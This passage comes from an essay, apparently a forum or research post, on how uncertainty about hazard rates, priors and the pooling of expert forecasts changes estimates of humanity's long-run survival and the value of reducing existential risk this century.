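The covariance measures whether high risk now tends to go with a valuable future. When the risk is constant but unknown, $G$ is $v/r_1$, so the product $r_1 G$ is $v$ whatever the prior. The covariance is then negative and cancels almost all the apparent gain from a longer expected future.

If the risk really falls over time, the same world has both the high risk now and the long future after it. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, a world that survives this century lasts 999 more on average, so $G$ is $1{,}000v$. Removing this century's risk is worth 20 percent of that, or $200v$. Thorstad's formula gives the same figure with $N=1$ and $f=1$.

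| Risk per century | Expected future | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 20% in every century | 4 centuries | v |
| Either 0.1% or 39.9% in every century, equally likely | 500 centuries | v |
| Known to fall from 20% to 15% and so on, matching the expected risk in the row above | 500 centuries | 125v |
| 20% this century, 0.1% in every later one | 800 centuries | 200v |

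The two middle rows have the same chance of survival at every date, so knowing those chances alone is not enough to tell whether making this century safe is worth $v$ or $125v$.

The gap can be infinite. Another reader suggested starting from a uniform prior over the risk per century, as in Laplace's rule of succession. The chance of surviving $n$ centuries is then $1/(n+1)$, so the expected number of centuries survived is $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \cdots$, which grows without limit. But removing this century's risk is still worth only $v$, because it is worth $v$ at every constant risk above zero.

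The objection therefore corrects Thorstad's estimate of how long humanity will last, because lasting uncertainty about the yearly risk makes a long future much more likely. His conclusion about value still holds, because that uncertainty doesn't make safety this century any more valuable.

### Assumptions that would change the result

The calculation assumes that the same unknown risk applies now and later. If this century's danger has a separate cause, uncertainty about later centuries does raise the value of removing it. Suppose a one-time risk of 20 percent this century is followed by a risk of either 0.1 or 39.9 percent a century, with equal probability. If the world survives this century, its future is worth $501v$ on average, regardless of the present danger. Removing that danger is therefore worth 20 percent of that, or about $100v$. If the later risk were known to be 20 percent a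 century, removing the present danger would be worth $v$.

This could describe AI if most of its danger is transition risk, which comes with the shift to advanced systems and then ends. But if AI remains hard to control, its danger is a state risk. The present and later dangers then share a cause, and the value falls back towards $v$.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives a more modest example by reworking Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent. If that risk is 0.5 percent a century, the programme affects only this century and ten billion people are alive at any time, each year of life saved costs $1,000 when the total existential risk is 20 percent a century and $50 when it is 1 percent. If both totals are equally likely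 and the biological risk is the same either way, the programme costs about $95 per expected year of life saved. If the total were known to be their average, 10.5 percent, it would cost $525. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so the uncertainty could change the decision whether to fund the programme.

If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, Thorstad's formula for the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ becomes $fv/r$ instead of $fv$. Low-risk worlds then count for more because they last long enough to reach the later, more valuable centuries. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 39.9 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth about $50v$, a hundred times its value when the risk is known to be 20 percent.

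Uncertainty raises the value of a lasting action in the same way. A 10 percent cut in the risk of every century is worth $56v$ in the uncertain case, compared with $0.56v$ at a known 20 percent. But few actions could lower the risk for that long. Thorstad points out that each generation would have to rely on later ones to keep the risk down, although it can neither watch nor punish them. If the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million per century.

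In the remaining case, the forecaster gives some probability to a real fall in risk. For example, there might be a 10 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, with the risk otherwise constant but unknown. Removing this century's risk is then worth about $21v$, nearly all of it from the 10 percent chance that the risk falls.

In the same discussion, Thorstad agreed that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would, on many assumptions, give risk reduction astronomical value. Those assumptions have to be generous, since with a later risk of 0.1 percent and no growth in value, a one-in-a-million chance adds only $0.0002v$. He also argued that nobody should give a strong time of perils even a small probability without a positive argument for it. Few quantities rise to a high level, then drop to almost nothing and stay there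 forever, and if the risk flared up again from time to time, reducing it now would be worth far less.

Other readers thought this too harsh. One pointed out that existential risk was low for most of human history, so a permanent jump to a high level would also be surprising, and a temporary one doesn't look especially unlikely by comparison. Another replied that if large changes are rare, the present level is more likely to persist than to reverse. Since the risk comes mainly from technology, general expectations about how quantities behave can't settle whether the jump is temporary, which depends on what would make the risk fall.

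### Would the risk really fall?

*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes for civilisation-wide virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad replies that these would help too little. Several countries already hold at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting the whole world under one government would multiply the number of people each of them has reason to protect by at most twenty. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs an increase orders of magnitude larger.

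Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or from people who had deliberately infected everyone there with a deadly virus. Distance might protect settlements around other stars, but humanity is many millennia from building any.

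Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic argument most seriously. Some economists think that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once the country is rich enough to value clean air more than extra goods, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk might follow the same path. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of danger, while pessimists worry mostly about technology. He also doubts that governments would spend what the model recommends, because each country would prefer that others pay for global safety.

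Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model so that technology itself raises the hazard. In the new version, the technology level $A$ sets the most that people could consume, and society chooses what share $x$ of that to consume in practice. The hazard is

$$\delta = \bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0, \quad \beta > 1$$

For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$, and technology doubles. If society still consumes everything it can, the hazard doubles. If it gives up 29 percent of the new maximum, the hazard stays the same and people still consume 41 percent more than before. Giving up slightly more would lower the hazard and still leave people consuming more than before. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so a sensible planner keeps lowering $x$.

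The authors believe the new model meets Thorstad's criticism. It does answer the complaint about consumption, but it doesn't remove the doubt about governments, because the fall in risk still depends on a planner who weighs the costs for everyone. The model gives a reason the risk could fall but can't show how likely real governments are to act like that planner.

Thorstad sets aside the most important argument here, that AI could itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting a single capable authority in charge of managing the remaining dangers. A reader noted that an AI able to wipe out people on several planets would, if it shared human goals, also be able to protect them from most other threats. On that view, a single event determines both whether people survive the present danger and how safe they are afterward. If this century's risk is 1 in 6, removing it is worth $167v$ if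 success with AI lowers the later risk to 0.1 percent a century, but only $0.83v$ if the later risk is still 20 percent a century.

### Survival without end

Along a known path, humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the cumulative hazard is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer from this that if the hazard is high now, a long future is possible only if the danger is temporary. A forecaster who is unsure of the path can give humanity some chance of lasting forever without being confident that the danger is temporary, as long as they give some probability to a path with a finite cumulative hazard.

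One of their examples shows the effect of this uncertainty. Safeguards improve with time while technology becomes more dangerous, and the hazard at time $t$ is $(1+t)^{k-2}$, where $k$ describes how fast technology advances. If $k$ is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is 13.5 percent. If $k$ is 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. A forecaster who thinks these two values of $k$ are equally likely should give lasting survival a 6.8 percent chance, the average of the two chances. Averaging the two hazards at each moment and then adding them up would give an infinite total and wrongly rule out lasting survival.

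Uncertainty also weakens the inference that, if risk is high now, humanity can have a long future only if the danger is temporary. Humanity can have a good chance of a long future even when the expected hazard is high now, because the true hazard may have been low all along. If the true hazard is 0.1 percent a century and never falls, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is 37 percent. Catastrophe is still certain eventually at that constant hazard, so this possibility adds nothing to the chance of surviving forever, but it can account for most of the chance of surviving 100,000 years.

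### A billion years

The same distinction settles much of a dispute about very small probabilities. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, the future would hold about $10^{16}$ lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then be worth 100 million lives.

Thorstad replies that this works only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. People today can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but not in the millionth. He adds that the reduction is larger than it sounds. A billion years is ten million centuries, and to have a $10^{-8}$ chance of surviving them all, humanity would need a constant risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk roughly 100,000 times higher.

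A reader replied that they already thought humanity's chance of surviving a billion years was better than $10^{-8}$, and suggested splitting the problem into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 percent chance of surviving the rest of the billion. The overall chance is one in a million. Raising the chance of surviving the first thousand years from 1 percent to 1.01 percent is enough to raise the overall chance by $10^{-8}$.

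Thorstad responded that anyone who holds this view is making a strong claim about the risk in later centuries and needs to argue for it, not just assign a probability. He accepted that a constant rate approximates the average well only if the risk varies little between centuries. But he thought averaging could also make the future look better than it is, because humanity loses more than the average suggests if most of the risk comes early.

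If the risk per century is constant but its level is uncertain, the chance of long-run survival can be far from negligible even when the expected risk this century is high. Suppose a forecaster gives 99 percent probability to a risk of 20 percent a century and 1 percent to a risk of one in ten million. The expected risk this century is 19.8 percent, which is a pessimistic estimate. The chance of surviving a billion years is still 0.37 percent, hundreds of thousands of times more than $10^{-8}$, and nearly all of it comes from the second possibility.

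The same example supports Thorstad on how much people can achieve. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the chance of surviving a billion years by only $3.7\times10^{-10}$, which is less than Bostrom's supposedly tiny reduction. The gain is so small because the world that could last a billion years has almost no risk to remove, and in the dangerous world the catastrophe will happen in a later century anyway.

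The reader's two stages avoid this because they allow the same world to be dangerous for the first thousand years and much safer afterwards. If the possibility with 1 percent probability is instead that the risk is 20 percent this century and one in ten million in each later century, removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving a billion years by 0.07 percentage points, two million times the earlier increase.

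### An uncertain rate and a growing civilisation

Tarsney lets the value of the future grow and is also unsure of the long-run risk. His model compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, by a deliberately cautious $2\times10^{-14}$. After that, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the second option is

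$$p\int_0^{t_f}\left(v_e + v_s\,n(t)\right)e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Here $p$ is the rise in the chance of survival, $v_e$ is the yearly value of life on Earth, $v_s$ is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and $n(t)$ is the number of stars settled by time $t$. The integral stops at $t_f$, when the universe can no longer support life. The rate of later events that would cancel the benefit is $r$. These events could either destroy civilisation or create another where there would otherwise have been none.

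The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, and the integral of $t^3e^{-rt}$ over all future time is $6/r^4$. Dividing $r$ by ten therefore makes the future about 10,000 times as valuable. With cautious values for the model's other parameters, work on existential risk does better than public health if $r$ is below about 0.000135 a year, a risk of 1.3 percent a century, according to a note in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the published version of Tarsney's paper.

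Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the rate is ten times that threshold and a 1 percent chance that it is a tenth of it. If the rate were known to be the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, existential risk work would achieve about one ten-thousandth as much as public health. If we instead average the results at the two rates, it achieves about a hundred times as much as public health. Tarsney therefore finds that allowing for uncertainty makes the case for working on the far future much more robust.

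Uncertainty helps here because Tarsney's model has two features that the Simple Model lacks. It keeps $p$ the same whatever the later rate is, so the danger of the next thousand years is separate from the danger that follows, and it lets the value of the future grow. Growth alone would be enough for uncertainty to help. If the same unknown rate $r$ applied from today and the money removed a fixed fraction of that rate for a thousand years, $p$ would shrink roughly in proportion to $r$ when $r$ is small. A rate ten times lower would then make the work about 1,000 times as valuable, instead of 10,000.

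But in the example, nearly all the value comes from the 1 percent chance of a low rate, and it depends on a change of only 2 in 100 trillion in the chance of survival. Tarsney warns that such a case may be fanatical, meaning that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine the choice. Someone who refuses to act on probabilities that small could accept the whole calculation and still choose public health.

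Thorstad also disputes the growth. If settlers need a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, about five light years away, civilisation spreads at a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The threshold then drops to 0.0000145 a year, or about 0.15 percent a century. He adds that the population may not grow at all. In projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, birth rates stay below replacement and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

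## Checking how far the answer depends on the prior

A small chance that the yearly risk is low can dominate a long-run forecast, as it does in Tarsney's model. Two forecasters can therefore agree on next year's risk, and on how uncertain they are about it, but give chances of surviving the next thousand years that differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

### Four priors with the same mean and spread

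People often summarise an uncertain quantity by its mean and standard deviation. In case B, the mean hazard is 2 percent a year and the standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points. The other three priors in the table have the same mean and standard deviation.

| Prior | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% on a hazard of 1%, 22% on 5.6% | 83% | 29% | 0.003% | practically zero |
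| Gamma | 83% | 32% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Case B: 50% on 0.1%, 50% on 3.9% | 83% | 46% | 18% | 0.002% |
| 47% on zero, 53% on 3.8% | 83% | 49% | 47% | 47% |

The mean and standard deviation of the prior determine the chance of survival exactly over two years and almost exactly over ten. Over longer periods, the chance also depends on the rest of the prior's shape. The gamma prior gives a lower chance than case B at 1,000 years but a higher one at 10,000, because it puts a little probability on hazards far below 0.1 percent and case B puts none there.

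Suppose a forecaster in case B finds 0.1 and 3.9 percent too precise and rounds them to zero and 4 percent. The mean stays at 2 percent and the standard deviation increases only to 2 points, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years rises from 18 to 50 percent.

This mean and standard deviation also limit how high and how low the answer can be. To find the highest answer, we use a quadratic curve that meets the survival curve $(1-p)^n$ at a hazard of zero and is tangent to it at 3.8 percent. The quadratic is never below the survival curve between 0 and 1, because the third derivative of $(1-p)^n$ is never positive there. The quadratic's average depends only on the mean and standard deviation, so it is the same for all these priors, and none of them can give a chance of survival higher than that average. The prior in the last row reaches this limit because it puts all its probability at zero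 and 3.8 percent, where the two curves meet.

By a similar argument, the lowest answer comes from a prior with a chance of about 1 in 2,700 that catastrophe is certain in the first year, and a hazard of 1.96 percent otherwise. The chance of survival is therefore between 14 and 49 percent over a century, and between practically zero and 47 percent over a thousand years.

### The weight near zero

How low a hazard must be to count as "near zero" depends on the period. A known yearly hazard of $1/T$ gives a 37 percent chance of surviving $T$ years. A hazard ten times lower gives 90 percent, and one ten times higher gives about 1 in 22,000. The chance of surviving a century therefore depends mostly on how much probability the prior gives to hazards below about 1 percent a year. For a thousand years, the threshold is about 0.1 percent. The gamma prior in the table, for example, gives a 3.7 percent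 probability to hazards below 0.1 percent and a 3.8 percent chance of surviving a thousand years.

Few people have evidence for how their prior divides probability among very low yearly risks. A century without catastrophe is only 1.09 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.01 percent as it is if the risk is 0.1 percent, so someone who started out unsure between the two would still be unsure.

Forecasts of extinction from AI differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with good forecasting records) estimated and debated threats to humanity. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 into constant yearly risks. Among the nonzero forecasts, the median was 0.013 percent a year and the mean was 0.12 percent. The 5th percentile was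 about 1 in 80 million and the 95th was 0.59 percent, nearly half a million times higher.

Seven forecasters, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo excluded them, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident, and assumed they meant an astronomically low risk. Excluding them is sensible and would change a forecast for this century only slightly. But someone who adopted the view of a randomly chosen forecaster would have a 4 percent chance of expecting humanity to escape extinction from AI forever if the zeros were included, and no chance if they were excluded.

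The forum essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that waiting won't settle such disagreements. For an asteroid, observations of its orbit move all reasonable models towards the same probability of impact. For AI, it argues, another year without catastrophe fits optimistic and pessimistic models about equally well, and even after a thousand safe years the answer would still depend mainly on the priors. This claim is too strong for case B, where a safe century favours the low hazard by 48 to 1. It is nearly right for two hazards that are both very low, and for a theory on which the danger begins only with systems nobody has built yet.

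### Pooling experts who disagree

A forecaster without a firm prior may want to borrow one from experts, and may be tempted to average their estimates of the yearly risk and compound the result. With Grilo's mean of 0.12 percent, this gives humanity a 30 percent chance of avoiding extinction from AI for 1,000 years.

As with a single forecaster's possible hazards, it is better to average the survival curves date by date. Half of the tournament's nonzero forecasts were at or below 0.013 percent a year. If those risks stayed constant, each would give at least an 88 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years, so this half contributes at least 44 percentage points to the average. The mean risk in the other half is at most 0.24 percent a year, which by Jensen's inequality adds at least 4 more. The pooled chance is therefore at least 48 percent, whereas compounding the mean risk of all the forecasts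 gives 30 percent. For 10,000 years, compounding the mean gives about 6 in a million, while averaging the curves gives at least 13 percent. The forecasters gave no opinion about such distant dates, so these figures illustrate only the gap between the methods.

Surveys of AI researchers already average curves in this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked when AI would reach various milestones. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points and then averaged the curves.

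Another survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), instead used the median of each parameter of the respondents' curves. This keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the result, but it can ignore the answers that most affect the chance of long-run survival. Suppose three experts put the yearly hazard at 0.1, 2 and 3.9 percent. The median is 2 percent, which gives a 13 percent chance of surviving a century and a 2 in a billion chance of surviving a thousand years. Averaging the three survival curves gives 35 percent for a century and 12 percent for a thousand years.

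Averaging forecasts can also give too little weight to the experts' combined evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each expert therefore splits nearly all the probability between the two beds they haven't checked. Together, their evidence shows that the monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the average of their forecasts gives that bed only 50 percent. Logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each bed and rescales the results to add up to 1, gives it about 95 percent when the experts have equal weights.

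The geometric mean failed earlier for the two biased coins, where exactly one description was right. It does better with the beds because each expert has ruled something out. If one AI expert had shown that models can't escape their developers' control, and another had shown that nobody could use them to build a biological weapon, each might still report a substantial risk because of the danger the other had ruled out. Averaging their forecasts would then overstate the risk. If they instead hold rival theories about how hard alignment is, averaging the curves is better.

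### When disagreement stands in for uncertainty

Economists have had the same problem with discount rates. Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists what rate to use for projects to limit climate change, and averaged the discount factors their answers implied. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, objected that the question had two possible meanings. If the economists were expressing ethical views, surveying more of them would only measure their disagreement more precisely, whereas if they were forecasting future interest rates, their errors would partly cancel.

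In that second case, the remaining uncertainty is the standard error, which is the spread of the answers divided by the square root of the number of independent experts. Freeman and Groom tried the cautious assumption that the survey was only as informative as 12 independent experts. The rate for a payment 400 years away was then 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under Weitzman's method. Weitzman's method also made the estimated damage from a ton of carbon three times as high.

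Errors in expert forecasts of AI risk might also cancel when the forecasts are averaged. Suppose the experts' estimates average 2 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If we treat that whole spread as uncertainty about a constant yearly risk, a gamma prior gives a 32 percent chance of surviving a century. If the panel is instead as informative as 12 independent experts, the standard error of the average is 0.55 points. Using that as the prior's standard deviation lowers the chance to 16 percent, close to the 13 percent for a known risk of 2 percent a year.

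Evidence from the persuasion tournament favours the larger figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. If they had disagreed because each side held information that the other lacked, sharing it should have brought them closer. They seem instead to have had different beliefs about how the world works. Recruiting a hundred more people who share one side's beliefs wouldn't show which side is right, so for someone who can't choose between them, the gap between the two sides' forecasts is a reasonable measure of uncertainty.

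This uncertainty persists only if the experts disagree about something lasting, such as the difficulty of alignment. If one expert expects a dangerous transition in 2030 and another expects an equally dangerous one in 2060, their estimates of risk will differ greatly for the next decade but agree for the next century. Compounding their yearly figures would make them appear to disagree about the chance of long-run survival, when they disagree only about timing.

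Agreement within a panel can also mislead. If every member held the beliefs of case B, they would all give the same answer for next year, even though each would be deeply unsure of the hazard.

Copied opinions are a further problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) used a question from the survey by Grace and colleagues to ask 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. For the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the range was 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 and a mean of 16.2.

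The models' agreement is weak evidence that the risk is near 10 percent. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Counting them as 241 more experts would shrink the standard error without adding much information about the hazard.

### Three models of the next thousand years

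The priors so far all assume a constant hazard. Assumptions about how the hazard changes over time can matter even more than the weight near zero. In a 2026 paper, Sepulveda-Jimenez asks for the probability that human civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. He calls the question deliberately ill-posed and answers it with three models.

The first is a time of perils. The second is a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves at random between phases, the chance of each move depends only on the present phase, and several causes of collapse compete. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop, neither of which anyone can observe directly.

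A shared factor in the prior makes the rates tend to be high or low together. Only the natural background risk has direct evidence, which comes from the long survival of the human species. For the other rates, Sepulveda-Jimenez updates the prior using the persuasion tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The method allows groups of forecasters to differ while using information from each group.

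The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years ranges from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, almost entirely because of the choice of model. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for such a long period depends more on the modeller's assumptions than on facts about the world.

Forecasts for 2100 can't settle the chance of long-run survival, because very different assumptions about the hazard fit the same forecast. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of catastrophe over the next 75 years is 10 percent. The probability over 1,000 years is also 10 percent if the danger ends after those 75 years, 60 percent if the hazard is constant but unknown, with an exponential prior, and 75 percent if the hazard is constant and known. If the hazard doubles every century, catastrophe is practically certain.

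In addition, the tournament's forecasts are about extinction, whereas the models are about collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez included a parameter relating the two, but the data barely changed its estimate from the prior.

The gap between 1 and 49 percent may overstate the effect of the models' structure. The lowest figure is labeled "post-alignment", which suggests that it describes a world where people have already solved alignment. If so, part of the gap comes from asking about a safer world. Averaging the models, as one would average experts' estimates, makes the answer depend on the weights, and no data show which weights are right. Equal weights on the two extremes give 25 percent, while putting 80 percent of the weight on the lower figure gives 11 percent.

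### What to report with a long-run figure

A long-run figure needs a stated event and period. The question that Kauk reused has no date, so nobody can convert its answers into yearly risks. Readers also need to know whether the event covers only catastrophes caused by AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, the median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 10 percent from AI alone and 15 percent from any cause.

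Readers also need the prior and the chance of survival at several dates, because a single number can't show whether the survival curve is levelling off. If the curve comes from experts, the wording of the question can affect their answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI would outperform humans at every task by given years, and others for the years by which that would reach given probabilities. The probability reached 50 percent in 34 years with the first wording and 17 with the second, so they used both and gave them equal weight.

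The most useful test is to halve the probability of a hazard near zero while keeping next year's risk the same. In case B, this means putting 25 percent probability on a hazard of 0.1 percent and 75 percent on one of 2.63 percent, which leaves the mean at 2 percent.

| Period | Case B | Weight on the low hazard halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 83% | 82% |
| 100 years | 46% | 28% |
| 1,000 years | 18% | 9% |

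The ten-year figure passes the test. Anyone who publishes the century figure should give both 46 and 28 percent, unless they can defend the higher weight. For the gamma prior, halving the weight on yearly risks below 0.1 percent lowers the chance of surviving a thousand years from 3.8 to 2.7 percent.

Evidence other than survival could reduce the dependence on the prior. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that rival camps agree in advance on a warning sign of catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. They would also have to agree on whether seeing it should raise or lower the estimated risk, because otherwise one camp might treat it as proof of danger and the other as a useful alarm. Suppose such an event has a 1 percent chance each year under the optimists' model and a 20 percent chance under the pessimists'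 model. Ten years without one would favour the optimists' model by a factor of 8.4, while ten safe years in case B favour the low hazard by a factor of only 1.5.

Some forecasts should not be extended as far as they are, because a trend that fits its data well can still fail far beyond them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended a trend in terrorist attacks to an attack large enough to kill everyone, and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. He advised readers not to take this number seriously, because the trend held over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extended it over seven more.

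The comment *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* gives a rule of thumb that a model with a constant, known risk of 1 in $n$ per period becomes wildly implausible far beyond $n$ periods, and may have subtler problems sooner. At 2 percent a year, $n$ periods is 50 years.

Treating the hazard as unknown removes that problem but still assumes the hazard is stable. For AI, that could stop being true within a few years, if developers change how they build their systems or complete the transition to far more capable ones. A forecaster should therefore name the earliest change that would make the present hazard a poor guide, and end the curve there. After that, the forecast needs a separate curve and a stated probability for each way the change could turn out.
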